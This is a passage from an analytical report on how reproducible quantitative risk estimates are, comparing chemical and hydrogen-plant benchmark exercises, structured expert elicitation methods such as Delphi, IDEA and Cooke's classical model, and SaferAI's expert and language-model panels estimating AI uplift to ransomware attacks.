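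The teams did agree that the plant exceeded the Dutch guideline for large accidents, which would tolerate an accident that kills ten people about once in 100,000 years. At that frequency, their estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000 deaths. They agreed in large part because the invented population was denser than any European country would allow so close to such a plant. With fewer people nearby, some teams would probably have passed the plant and others failed it. Abrahamsson concludes that comparing such results with a fixed limit is "a fairly arbitrary exercise" unless analysts describe and discuss their uncertainties.

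### A hydrogen refuelling station

A later European exercise dealt with a technology with much less of a track record. *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, by Ham, Marangon and colleagues, describes how nine organisations from seven countries assessed an imaginary hydrogen refuelling station near flats, shops and a school. The organisations worked from the same description but could choose their own scenarios and methods.

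Two participants used a risk matrix, a grid that sorts accidents by likelihood and severity and colours the worst combinations red. The University of Pisa put more than 20 scenarios in the red area, even after allowing for safety equipment. The Norwegian company GexCon put all of its scenarios in the green area, which means that the station needed no further safety measures. Ham and colleagues found that the two had divided the axes of their grids differently, so it was impossible to tell from the colours whether the participants disagreed about the station or only about what to call severe.

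The participants also made very different assumptions about whether leaking hydrogen would catch fire. Some assumed it always would, while one put the chance that it would not as high as 85%.

The first results varied so much that the organisers could hardly compare them. They added a second stage, in which six organisations modelled four leaks of specified size, pressure and location. For a leak inside the compressor building, the estimates of how fast hydrogen would escape were close, at 0.8 to 1.4 kilograms a second. But the estimates of the peak pressure if the hydrogen exploded ranged from 0.2 to 12 bar, a factor of 60. According to the exercise's guide, 0.3 bar is enough to destroy any building not designed to withstand explosions.

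Ham and colleagues attribute the differences in estimated pressure mainly to assumptions about the walls, because walls that give way early let the pressure escape before it builds up. The organisers had specified the leak in detail but not the building's strength. The choice of method also mattered, even within one company. GexCon calculated 12 bar, the highest figure, with a detailed computer simulation and 0.4 bar, one of the lowest, with a simpler method.

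### Whether standard methods narrowed the spread

The Netherlands tried to solve the problem by law. In a Dutch comparison published in 2001, consultants using different software had reached significantly different results. These differences mattered because the country bans homes wherever the risk exceeds one in a million a year. In 2006 the government chose a single program, a restricted version of SAFETI, for use with a manual that fixes the scenarios, failure rates and many other inputs. For a storage tank, for example, the manual prescribes just three leaks.

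*Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* (Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues, 2013) reviews the first five years or so of the method's use. It reports that results became substantially more uniform, authorities could check the calculations more easily, and there were fewer disputes. It does not describe several teams analysing the same plant before and after the change, so nobody can quantify the improvement.

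The analysts differed in competence even though they used the standard method. About 190 organisations had a licence, which required one employee to take a four-day course, but together they did only about 250 analyses a year, so many had little practice. The quality of their work varied widely. Some left the default settings in place and so ignored ammonia or other chemicals that could flow out of connected pipes.

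Even experienced users of the same model can get different results. ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III* describes a comparison between 2021 and 2024 in which 21 groups from Europe and North America modelled ammonia releases measured in field trials in the 1980s and 1990s. When several groups used the same model, their predictions still differed in most cases.

A more serious criticism of the Dutch method is that it hides disagreement instead of resolving it. In *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning* (2013), van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues examined how the method handles the explosion of a tank of liquefied petroleum gas at a filling station. They traced the manual's failure rate to three studies from 1969 to 1975, which mainly concerned steam vessels. Dutch analysts had cut the rate at least tenfold in the late 1970s without a thorough argument. The UK's figure for this kind of explosion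 at fixed installations was 40 to 140 times higher than the Dutch one.

Every Dutch analyst would use the same explosion rate, so their results would agree, but van Xanten and colleagues call the method's robustness "artificially high". They show that the line for a one-in-a-million risk, which lay 50 metres from the filling point, would move to 100 metres if the explosion were 50% more likely and to 190 metres if it were ten times as likely.

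The manual keeps a rule about ignition that van Xanten and colleagues consider physically wrong, and the stated reason is consistency with earlier analyses. Uijt de Haag and colleagues, whose institute maintains the method, acknowledge that improvements may be delayed because updating the software means changing the law, and a new model can shift the boundaries of land where people may build. Analysts may propose a better model for a particular site, but the authorities had received only two requests in five years. Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance to avoid a similar rigidity.

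Standardisation probably did narrow the spread, by moving judgments from many analysts to the few people who wrote the manual. This may be a worthwhile trade for a planning authority that needs to treat companies alike, but it does not make the results more accurate. Few researchers check whether such analyses are accurate. In *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers note that there is much less academic work on their validity than their wide use would suggest.

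### How an ammonia store differs from an AI model

Analysts of chemical plants have two large advantages over analysts of frontier AI, the first of which is data. Pipes, valves and tanks have failed often enough for regulators and companies to compile databases, and the ASSURANCE teams had more than a dozen such sources. There are few recorded cases of serious harm from AI systems, so analysts have to guess many quantities, as one ASSURANCE team did for the accidental movement of a truck. Guesses of this kind produced the only spread that stayed above 10,000 after the organisers had fixed the other assumptions.

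The second advantage is that the teams left sabotage aside and could treat most failures as random, so past rates of pipe breaks were a reasonable guide to future ones. Criminals and hostile governments look for the weakest point and change their approach when a developer blocks it. An analyst of AI misuse therefore has to predict what attackers will try next as well as how often they will succeed. One new jailbreak can also defeat several safeguards that looked independent.

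These differences suggest that independent teams would disagree about AI at least as much as the engineers did, but the huge ratios between the engineers' estimates do not apply directly to AI. They arose partly because the accidents were so rare. If one team estimates a chance of 2 in 100 million, another team's estimate can be thousands of times higher. In Murray and colleagues' ransomware study, no step had a chance of success below 50%, so another team's estimate could be at most twice as high. Large ratios are more likely for the number of attackers or the chance of a rare catastrophe, because those estimates are not so close to an upper limit.

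Many of the engineers' disagreements also came from assumptions that would have been easy to write down, such as the length of a pipe or the strength of a wall. Lauridsen and colleagues recommend that analysts report such assumptions clearly enough for an authority to trace and judge them, although they admit that complete reporting is difficult. AI threat models contain similar assumptions.

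## Trials of structured expert elicitation

The engineering teams disagreed partly because nobody had told them which pipe length to assume or what "rupture" meant. Structured elicitation is meant to prevent such disagreements by using a fixed procedure to question experts and combine their answers. Murray and colleagues used one such procedure, IDEA, to estimate AI risk. Two older procedures, Delphi and Cooke's classical model, have been in use for decades.

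### Delphi and IDEA

Olaf Helmer and others at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator sends a questionnaire to experts, who answer without meeting. The facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers without names, and the experts can revise their own answers. This repeats until the answers settle, and the facilitator reports a result such as the median. Anonymity should make it harder for experts to defer to a senior colleague.

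IDEA is a modified Delphi with a single round of discussion. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe its four steps:

1. Investigate: the experts clarify what the questions mean, research them and privately write down their estimates.
2. Discuss: the facilitator shows everyone's estimates under code names, and the experts compare evidence and sort out misunderstandings. They don't have to reach a consensus.
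3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second set of estimates.
4. Aggregate: the analyst combines the second estimates, usually by taking the average.

For each quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the two limits. The limits come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Letting experts choose their own confidence level also reduces overconfidence.

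The analyst then converts all the ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert is 60% confident that a ransomware group makes 100 to 400 attempts a year, with a best guess of 200. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60, which gives 67 to 467. The expert can change this range in the second round if it looks wrong. For the probability of a single event, IDEA drops the confidence question, because few people can say how confident they are in a probability.

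### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's method tests the experts and gives more weight to those who do well. The experts answer test questions from their field alongside the real questions. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. The truth should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time.

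In an invented example, two experts answer ten test questions whose true answers are 22%, 33%, 37%, 43%, 48%, 52%, 57%, 63%, 68% and 81%. For every question, the cautious expert gives the values 30%, 50% and 70%, and the confident expert gives 40%, 50% and 60%.

| | Expected on average | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
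| Between the 5th and 50th | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50th and 95th | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95th | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration score | | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information score | | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Calibration × information | | 0.46 | 0.002 |
| Weight | | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The calibration score measures how well the counts fit the expected ones. For each of the four ranges, the analyst takes the observed share of answers, *s*, and the expected share, *p*, and calculates *s* × ln(*s*/*p*). The analyst then adds the four results and multiplies the sum by twice the number of questions, which gives 0.9 for the cautious expert and 15.0 for the confident one. The analyst uses a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom to convert this number into the score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019)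 describe this as treating experts as statistical hypotheses.

The information score is higher when an expert concentrates probability in narrower ranges. It compares the expert's probabilities with an even spread over all possible values, here 0 to 100. For each range, the analyst calculates *p* × ln(*p*/*r*), where *p* is the probability the expert gives the range and *r* is the share of the scale it covers, and adds up the results. The cautious expert's four ranges cover 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the scale, which gives a score of 0.55.

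An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. Calibration affects the weight more, so the confident expert gets almost no weight despite having twice the information score. Analysts can also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to experts who fall below it.

Weights based on ten questions can be sensitive to small changes in the true answers. If two of those answers had been 42 and 58 instead of 37 and 63, the confident expert's calibration score would have been 0.10 and their weight 20%. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) warn against reading much into differences between scores above about 0.05. They recommend at least 15 test questions, whereas earlier guidance suggested eight to ten.

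### Convergence, accuracy and agreement between panels

A protocol might bring the members of a panel closer together, make their combined answer more accurate, or lead a second panel to the same answer. Only agreement between panels is reproducibility, and a protocol can achieve one of these without the others. In another invented example, two panels estimate the chance that an attack succeeds:

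| | Panel A's estimates | Panel A's average | Panel B's estimates | Panel B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 2%, 5%, 8%, 25% | 10% | 3%, 5%, 12%, 20% | 10% |
| After discussion | 20%, 22%, 24%, 26% | 23% | 3%, 4%, 4%, 5% | 4% |

A pessimist persuaded panel A, and an optimist persuaded panel B. The members of each panel now agree much more closely, but the panels' averages, which were identical before, differ by a factor of nearly six. If the true chance is 10%, both panels also became less accurate. Someone who saw only panel A's estimates might take their narrow range as a sign of reliability.

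Delphi's users have often treated agreement within a panel as the goal, but they don't usually define consensus (Duffield, 1993, *The Delphi technique*). About 25 years after Delphi was invented, OBrien reviewed the research in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* and concluded that the method's validity had still not been established.

### Whether IDEA improves accuracy

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested IDEA on questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many days the water would be warmer than 28°C. Of the 76 people randomly assigned to eight groups, 58 completed both rounds. The researchers later obtained the true answers to 13 of the 14 questions.

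| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Typical individual's error | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Typical group's error | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| True answers inside a typical group's 80% ranges | 69% | 77% |

The error scale runs from zero to about 0.3. Much of the benefit came from averaging, since the groups' first-round averages were already more accurate than the typical individual's revised estimates. The average of all 58 people was no more accurate than that of a typical group of five to nine.

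The second round made a smaller difference. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. But the typical group improved on only 52% of the questions where its average changed, hardly better than chance. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group that revised its estimates without feedback or discussion, so some of the improvement may have come simply from thinking again.

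Some of the benefit came from correcting mistakes. For one question, participants estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count in a two-minute tow along a reef. One participant changed an answer from 60 to 0.6 after realising the mistake. In the guide's example of the same question, one extreme answer had pulled a group's average up to 10.16. After discussion, three people revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. But everyone else had answered 0.50 or less from the start, so taking the median would have removed most of the error without any discussion.

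Hemming and colleagues found little sign in their trial that people converged because they wanted to conform, which is a worry among critics of group discussion. The typical participant changed only three of 13 best guesses, and the typical width of people's ranges stayed the same. However, the participants used code names and exchanged comments through the facilitator, so a company's employees discussing their own product in a meeting might find it harder to disagree.

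The trial could have tested reproducibility, because eight groups answered the same questions separately, but the researchers scored each group only against the true answers. Two groups can have the same error score even if one group's estimates are too high and the other's are too low. The same facilitator also clarified two ambiguous questions for every group, so even close agreement between the groups would not show that another research team would get the same answers.

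### Whether performance weights improve accuracy

Cooke argues for testing experts because many of them perform poorly. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. In Hemming and colleagues' trial, neither years of experience nor people's ratings of their own expertise predicted accuracy, so choosing experts by reputation is a poor alternative to testing them.

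In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in the same 33 studies. The panels had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. When the researchers set the weights and judged the results on the same questions, performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. That comparison favors performance weights because experts are rewarded for answers the analyst has already seen.

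A fairer test sets the weights using some of the questions and scores the results on the rest. When 80% of the questions set the weights, performance weights had the higher combined score (calibration times information) in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 26 wins would be about one in 1,000. But the average advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4.

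Performance weights did better because they produced more informative answers. Their information score was about twice that of equal weights, but their calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. Colson and Cooke regard this loss as small, because individual experts' calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands. An analyst who mainly fears being surprised by a catastrophe might still prefer equal weights.

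Earlier researchers had reached conflicting conclusions about performance weights. Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, a result that could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40.

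Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against his method. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, and together they predict 50%. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, which lowers the combined forecast for tails to 32%. Removing a head does the same to the forecast for heads, so the test always moves the forecast away from the result that was removed. This is a good objection to Clemen's test, though Cooke has an obvious interest in the outcome. The example also shows how much one question can change the weights.

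Splitting the test questions differently cannot show whether people who do well on them also do well on the real questions, which rarely have known answers. Hanea and Nane recommend test questions about future events in the same field, and regard questions about past events in a neighbouring field as a last resort. One study of a parasite in a new host, an oyster species, had to use test questions about other combinations of parasites and oysters. Experts on AI misuse are in a similar position because so little serious harm has been recorded. A test about past ransomware attacks might identify people who know ransomware well without showing who can predict what criminals will do with a new AI model.

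Performance weights might make panels less reproducible. In 12 of the 33 studies, the weighted answer was the best-scoring expert's alone. Averaging the estimates of nine independent experts makes the result vary a third as much as one expert's estimate does, but most of that benefit disappears if one person gets all the weight. But two panels might agree more if the test picked out the people closest to the truth in each. No second panel answered the same questions in any of these comparisons, so they cannot show whether weighting makes panels more or less reproducible.

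Two panels could give identical answers, weight their experts equally, and still report very different uncertainty if they combine the answers by different rules. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 5 to 25, with a median of 15, and another's is 40 to 60, with a median of 50. Averaging the limits, as IDEA usually does, gives a range of 22.5 to 42.5, most of which lies outside both experts' ranges. Averaging their full probability distributions, as Cooke's method does, gives about 6 to 59.

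In Colson and Cooke's data, averaging the experts' percentiles failed a basic calibration test in 18 of the 33 studies, while averaging their distributions with equal weights failed in only one. Hemming and colleagues recognise the problem in their guide, but keep the simpler method of averaging percentiles until researchers have tested alternatives for IDEA.

### What happens when several panels answer the same questions

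The most direct evidence on reproducibility comes from medicine. Doctors use a version of Delphi called the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method to decide when an operation is justified. Panel members separately rate how appropriate the operation would be for each patient described to them, meet to discuss the cases, and rate them again. They generally agree more in the second round, but this doesn't show that a different panel would give the same ratings.

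*The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse* (Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues, 1998) tested whether separate panels would reach the same conclusions about two procedures, coronary revascularisation (restoring blood flow to the heart) and hysterectomy (removing the womb). For each procedure, the researchers randomly selected three panels of nine experts from lists supplied by medical societies, keeping the mix of specialties similar. The panels rated the same cases from 1 to 9, and the researchers used the final ratings to classify each operation.

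| Judgment | Agreement between panels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Heart procedure is inappropriate | 94% to 96% | 0.52 |
| Heart procedure is necessary | 92% to 93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 70% to 88% | 0.51 |

For the heart procedure, kappa was much lower for inappropriate operations than for necessary ones. Judging by the figures, the panels called only about one case in 20 inappropriate and often disagreed about which ones.

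When Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's criteria to real patients, the proportion of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100%, meaning it was about twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's. The proportion classed as necessary varied by 20%. They concluded that the method could help to compare groups of patients but should not by itself determine an individual's treatment.

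*The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity for assessing overuse* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012) reviewed studies of the method and reached a more favourable conclusion. Shekelle co-wrote the review. The two conclusions are compatible, because a method can be reliable enough to compare hospitals without being reliable enough to decide one case. Deciding whether a particular AI model has crossed a threshold is closer to deciding one case.

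Panels can also differ when they define a concept. *Conducting Online Expert panels* describes four panels, with 119 people in total, that considered which of 11 features define continuous quality improvement, an approach to improving healthcare. The participants rated the features online, discussed them anonymously and rated them again. Each panel's final list had six to eight features. Nine features appeared on at least one list, but only three appeared on all four.

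Pairs of these panels agreed on an average of 71% of the features, compared with the 55% expected by chance (kappa = 0.36). Kappa was somewhat higher between the two larger panels (0.38) than between the two smaller ones (0.24), but 11 features are too few to show much about the effect of panel size. The lists would probably have differed more if each panel had started from scratch.

In both studies, the organisers recruited similar panels and gave them identical questions. Two AI developers would choose their own experts and word their own questions, so they would probably agree less.

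### Structured techniques in intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies have tried to improve how individual analysts reason. In one method, analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists several explanations, marks how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop analysts from looking only for support for their first idea.

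Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not on a problem whose correct answer could be calculated. The analysts trained in the technique did not follow all its steps. The researchers found mixed evidence that it reduced bias towards a favoured hypothesis, and found that it may make judgments less consistent and less accurate.

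In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami also found that the technique did not improve accuracy. Analysts who used it were better at judging which information was useful, but those who used no set method gave slightly more accurate probabilities. Statistically adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100%, and then averaging the analysts' answers, reduced the average error by 61%.

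These experiments show that a sensible procedure can fail to improve judgment even among trained professionals, though they do not show that every structured technique fails. As in the reef trial, averaging several people's answers reliably improved accuracy.

### Who chooses the scenarios

Even if a panel's estimates were perfectly reproducible, they would still depend on the questions it was given. In Murray and colleagues' method, the modellers choose the scenarios and pathways before the experts estimate anything. If two teams ask about different attacks, IDEA and Cooke's method cannot make their threat models agree. Discussion may reveal a missing step or a question that makes no sense, but someone still has to decide whether to change the model.

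Protocols can also help produce the list of threats itself. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* recruited 33 people from eight countries to submit issues involving AI, national security and the enhancement of human performance. The participants scored the issues privately, discussed them and scored them again, following the IDEA protocol. Collecting issues from many people gives an overlooked danger more chances to reach the list than having one team write the questions. But there was only one panel, so nobody knows how many of the same issues a second group of 33 would have raised.

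## Estimates of AI risk by expert panels and language models

In two SaferAI studies of AI-enabled cyberattacks, security experts followed the IDEA protocol for structured elicitation. The first study divided its participants into two groups and published everyone's answers, so readers can compare the groups, although neither study was designed to measure reproducibility.

### Two groups with the same evidence

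In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked participants to estimate how much an AI model would raise the chance of success at one step of a cyberattack. In the scenario, a criminal group has used targeted emails to get into the systems of a large American company and now has to create and install malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance of success at this step at 25% without AI.

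The researchers measured the AI model's ability with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Each puzzle's difficulty is the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers picked five puzzles, ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours, and asked participants how likely the criminals would be to succeed if each one were the hardest puzzle the AI could solve. Participants had seven and a half minutes to read the material and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise their answers.

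Nine of the 20 invited experts attended. Two left halfway through, and the researchers excluded two others who had misunderstood the question. The published table has complete answers from five people, three in group A and two in group B. It also has answers on the first two puzzles from one more person in each group. The organisers had put people from the same organisation in different groups and mixed the public and private sectors in each group.

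| Fastest human time for the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A, first answers | Group A, final answers | Group B, first answers | Group B, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 27–35% | 28–29% | 25–75% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–55% | 35–45% | 25.1–30% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 30–50% | 32–45% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 40–60% | 55–60% | 32–35% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 65–75% | 70–75% | 37–38% | 38% |

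Discussion reduced disagreement within each group but not between the two. On the four-hour puzzle, group A's range shrank from 20 points to 5 and group B's from 3 to 0, while the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. On the hardest puzzle, the gap barely changed from about 33 points. Group B's final answers alone would not have shown this disagreement.

The gap looks even wider when the answers are expressed as uplift. For the hardest puzzle, group A's average answer was 47 points above the 25% baseline and group B's was 13 points above it, so group A expected 3.6 times as much uplift as group B. The average of all five final answers is 58%, nearly 12 points from the closest individual answer.

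The question stipulated what the AI could do, so the groups did not dispute it. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B argued that a puzzle is an isolated problem, while real malware development involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. Murray and colleagues call the distance between a test result and its real-world consequences the inference gap. They conclude that more puzzles of the same kind won't close it.

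It is hard to tell how much of the gap the discussions caused. Before anyone had talked, group A's answers ranged from 27% to 35%, slightly higher than the roughly 25% given by two people in group B. A third person in group B said 75% but lowered it to 30% after the discussion. From the second puzzle onwards, people had already heard their group's arguments when they gave their first answers. One member of group B noted beside the hardest puzzle that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about its difficulty and more about whether it resembled a real network. The discussion therefore probably spread group B's argument, but with two or three people in a group, chance could also have put like-minded experts together.

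The workshop had other weaknesses. Some participants felt pressure to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. They also asked what defences the company had, how long the criminals had to finish, and whether the AI could solve the puzzle every time or only once. These are unstated assumptions, like the pipe lengths in the ammonia exercise, and the organisers could have specified them in advance. But settling the main disagreement in advance would have meant telling the experts what a solved puzzle proves, which is what the organisers wanted to find out.

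### Nine experts on one ransomware attack

The second study, from December 2025, is the analysis of ransomware against small firms described at the start. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine answered in their own time and met online between rounds. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in short-term forecasting tournaments, led the discussion.

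The model multiplies the number of groups, the attempts per group, the chance of success and the damage per attack, so modest effects of AI on each factor compound quickly. As a hypothetical example, if AI raised the number of groups by 20%, the attempts per group by 50%, the success rate by 40% and the damage per attack by 10%, expected harm would be about 2.8 times as high.

The experts estimated AI's effect on ten components of these factors. Five were steps in the attack, such as getting into the network and spreading through it. The researchers skipped steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. The other five components were the number of groups, the number of attempts, the chance that the victim pays, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery. Each expert had to make 50 best guesses, one for each component at each of five levels of AI ability, and give a range, a confidence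 level and reasons for each guess.

Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

Murray and colleagues point out that this may be because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Even if AI made all five of the estimated attack steps certain to succeed, the chance of a successful attack would rise only about ninefold, from 6.4% to 59%.

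The March workshop suggests that experts can disagree about probabilities too, when the starting estimate leaves them room to move. Their final answers ranged from 25.5% to 30% for the easiest puzzle and from 38% to 75% for the hardest. The malware step started at 25%, whereas the five steps in the ransomware study started at 50% to 80%. The chance that a victim pays started lower, at 30%, and was among the probabilities that the ransomware experts disputed most. On this evidence, I would not assume that experts will agree on the probabilities in a threat model.

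Much of the argument in the online meeting was about criminals rather than AI, and better tests of hacking ability would settle little of it. On the number of attackers, some experts said the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation is being accepted by one, and the LockBit gang had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could manage alone with old, publicly available ransomware code. On the number of attempts, one side said AI would speed up the slowest technical work, and the other said more attacks would attract unwanted attention. On whether victims would pay, the experts were unsure if an AI that is good at coding would also be good at negotiating.

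### How well the experts knew their own uncertainty

Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges. If everyone has the same information, an expert who disagrees with the rest has some reason to be less sure. For each expert, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the group's average. The correlations were between 0.08 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

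An expert with a correlation of 0.8 usually gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the others'. For the expert at 0.08, the width of the range was almost unrelated to how far the others disagreed. This expert may still have been right, since a lone dissenter sometimes knows something that the others don't. But a developer who consulted only this expert could not have used the stated range to guess what a second expert would say.

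Two experts gave answers that looked like mistakes. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, which would mean that AI made the criminals much less effective. Murray and colleagues suspect that this expert ignored the baseline. Another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability on one factor. Both answers could reflect real opinions, but a facilitator would want to check with the experts.

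How the experts' answers are combined also affects the result. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles all four main factors, a 16-fold increase in harm, and another expects no change. Averaging their totals gives an 8.5-fold increase. Averaging their answers for each factor first gives 1.5 for all four, which multiplies to about a fivefold increase. Murray and colleagues draw all the factors in each simulation from one expert, which is closer to averaging totals. This keeps each expert's view of the attack coherent, but lets one very worried person raise the average a great deal. In the human panel's results, a minority of high values pulled the average increase in risk above the middle half of the simulated values. A second panel without the people behind those values could have reported a much smaller increase.

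### What the organisers had already decided

Murray and colleagues gave the nine experts a finished model, including the baseline figures and the benchmark for each factor. With only one panel, the study shows how much experts differ within a given model but cannot show whether another team would have built the same one. The researchers recognise that reviewers may anchor on a finished baseline. They suggest having several experts build risk models separately and then reconcile them, at greater expense. Comparing those models before reconciling them would directly test reproducibility.

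There is some evidence that the structure could have been different. In the March study, SaferAI treated everything between installing the malware and achieving the criminals' aims as one step. The December model splits that part into several steps, including spreading through the network (65% chance of success), collecting data (90%), keeping in contact with the malware (90%) and getting the data out (85%). Multiplying those four probabilities gives 45%, but an expert asked directly for the combined chance might have given a different figure. Another team, Rodriguez and colleagues, measured how much AI reduces the cost of each step instead of how much it raises the chance of success. Murray and colleagues describe that approach in their method paper as complementary to their own, but the two kinds of result are hard to compare.

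The organisers also had to decide where existing AI models stood on their scale of ability. One of their two benchmarks, BountyBench, consists of flaws in real software and has no difficulty ratings, so they used a language model to rank 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. The best system with published results had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. Murray and colleagues added up these ranks to get 113. Since the numbers from 1 to 14 total 105, they treated the system as able to solve the first 14 tasks and nothing harder. Another analyst could have justified choosing 5 or 41 instead.

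They then needed the hardest task below that cut-off among those the human experts had considered. They name a task that they rank 13th in the text but 16th, above the cut-off, in their list of the tasks shown to experts. By that list, they should have used the task ranked third. The human panel's estimate for existing AI may therefore assume a somewhat more capable system than the organisers intended.

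A second panel would also be hard to keep separate from the first. Few people know both AI and cybercrime well, and three of the named participants in the March workshop are co-authors of the December report.

### What later events can test

Larger panels exist for the rarest and worst outcomes. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 170 people, half of them superforecasters and half subject experts, to debate 59 questions about long-run risks. Participants made forecasts and could revise them after discussion, first in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, then in groups that combined the two. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard for the risk of biological catastrophe. The panel's size and the participants' track records are good reasons to prefer these forecasts to one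 analyst's guess. But those records come from short-term questions, and skill at those may not carry over to events that have never happened.

It will take a long time to learn which of these forecasts is more accurate. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI-enabled biological catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 1%. The first would put the chance of ten years without a catastrophe at 99%, and the second would put it at 90%. Because these predictions are so close despite the tenfold disagreement about annual risk, a decade without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

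Forecasters can make part of a risk estimate testable by attaching a condition to it. According to Murray and colleagues, Righetti and Halstead estimated how much more likely a lone terrorist would be to cause an epidemic if, for example, the share of science students who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza rose by ten percentage points. A controlled trial could in principle test whether AI causes such a rise, but not whether the estimate of what terrorists would then do is right.

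The cyber estimates have the same two parts. When SaferAI held its first workshop, leading models could reliably solve Cybench puzzles that took the fastest human team up to about half an hour. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about half of the puzzles that took 21 to 90 minutes and 14% of the harder ones. AI had soon reached the level at which the two groups' estimates began to diverge. For the 42-minute puzzle, group A's final answers averaged 41.5% and group B's 28%. Although AI had met the condition, this did not show which group was right, because criminals do not publish their failed attempts.

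Murray and colleagues argue that numerical models are at least easier to refute than words such as "significantly". If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly statistics show none, something in the model is wrong. This test works for very large effects, but year-to-year variation could hide smaller ones. The average ransom payment in Sophos's surveys, for example, rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in another.

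Given this uncertainty, some researchers think that analysts should not give exact probabilities. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering about an order of magnitude, and to record their evidence and assumptions. Broad bands better reflect how little anyone knows, and two analysts will more often choose the same one. But analysts who choose the same band may still disagree widely. The March groups' averages of 72% and 38% for the hardest puzzle would both fall in a band from 10% to 100%. Estimates of 0.9% and 1.1%, which hardly differ, could fall into different bands.

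### Language models as estimators

Human panels are slow and expensive. One risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues used human experts for only one of their nine scenarios. For the other eight, they used only the five simulated experts, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. The close match is encouraging, but both panels started from the same baselines, and most of these were high, which limited how far the estimates could differ. If a step already succeeds 70% of the time and AI can only help, every estimate must fall between 70% and 100%. Estimating quantities was a harder test, and there the simulated panel's estimates were up to 70% lower than the human panel's.

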